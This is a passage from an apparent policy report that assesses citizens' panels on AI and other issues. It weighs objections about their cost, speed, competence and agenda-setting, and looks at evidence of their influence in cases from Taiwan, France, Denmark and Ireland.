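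| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 | Too few to generalise | Not the summit's declaration | Governments |
| Taiwan's panel on scams, 2024 | About 450 | Unclear | Probably helped a law to pass | The ministry and legislature |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | Not measured | Some changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| EU panel, 2026 | About 150 | Unclear | Too early to know | The European Commission |

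### Whether panels are too slow, costly or ill-informed

Cost is a weak objection to panels on national policy. "GM Nation?" cost about £500,000, and France spent more than €5 million on a 2019–20 climate convention of 150 citizens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in Washington in three months of 2026. The cost of a panel would be harder to justify for every minor technical rule.

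Speed is a more serious problem. Taiwan's panel discussed the issue for only a day, but the organisers had to prepare for it, and the European panel took three months. Both are too slow for an emergency, but a panel can recommend limits in advance. Three months is also short compared with the more than five years the EU needed before it could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

The evidence that citizens can learn enough to take part is encouraging, with some limits. Given time to study, Danish citizens could question economists effectively, and the residents who reviewed Harvard's gene-splicing laboratory reached a workable compromise. In Anthropic's pilots, people who knew nothing about generative AI gave such poor data that the researchers screened out such people from the main exercise. The Manchester panellists said they felt more confident about questioning companies afterwards,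 but the Rutgers survey suggests that confidence can grow faster than knowledge.

Small numbers are less of a problem with panels of at least 100 members, but even a large panel can't represent every group that AI might harm. Organisers could run several panels on the same question. If three panels that heard different witnesses all recommended the same limit, that would be much more convincing than a recommendation from one.

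The strongest objection to the company exercises is that the companies set the agenda. Anthropic's participants could suggest rules for a chatbot but had no say in whether the company should build a more powerful one. OpenAI chose the prompts its participants saw. Neither company asked how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable, though developers' interests differ most from the public's on that question. Having a public body choose the question would help, but a government that wants AI investment may also avoid asking about acceptable risk.

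### What goes with influence

The OECD's 2020 review of citizens' panels on all subjects found information on what happened to the recommendations of 55 panels. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations from about three-quarters of these panels, and carried out none from only six. These figures almost certainly overstate the panels' influence. Organisers are more likely to publish results they are proud of, and many panels covered local matters such as town planning. An authority can also carry out more than half of a panel's recommendations by accepting the easy ones and rejecting the most important one.

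In Denmark and Taiwan, the panels that seem to have had influence reported shortly before legislators had to decide, on a question narrow enough for its answer to be written into a rule. They were also run by a body that belonged to the state or worked closely with it. The People's Panel on AI lacked these advantages. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from a handful of cases, and causation may run the other way, because a minister who already wants to act has good reason to organise a panel at the right moment and ask it a precise question.

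A promise to respond makes it harder for a government to stay silent, but doesn't oblige it to agree. The British government replied to "GM Nation?" and still refused a ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals "without a filter", then rejected three of them immediately and weakened others. Members of the convention gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

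Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had a more definite route to a decision, because a parliamentary committee was formally required to consider its 2017 report. The government then called a referendum, and in 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. That was close to the share of assembly members who had wanted abortion to be available for any reason. Irish opinion had been changing for years, so the ban might have ended anyway. But the assembly showed nervous politicians that ordinary people could support a much more liberal law after hearing both sides.
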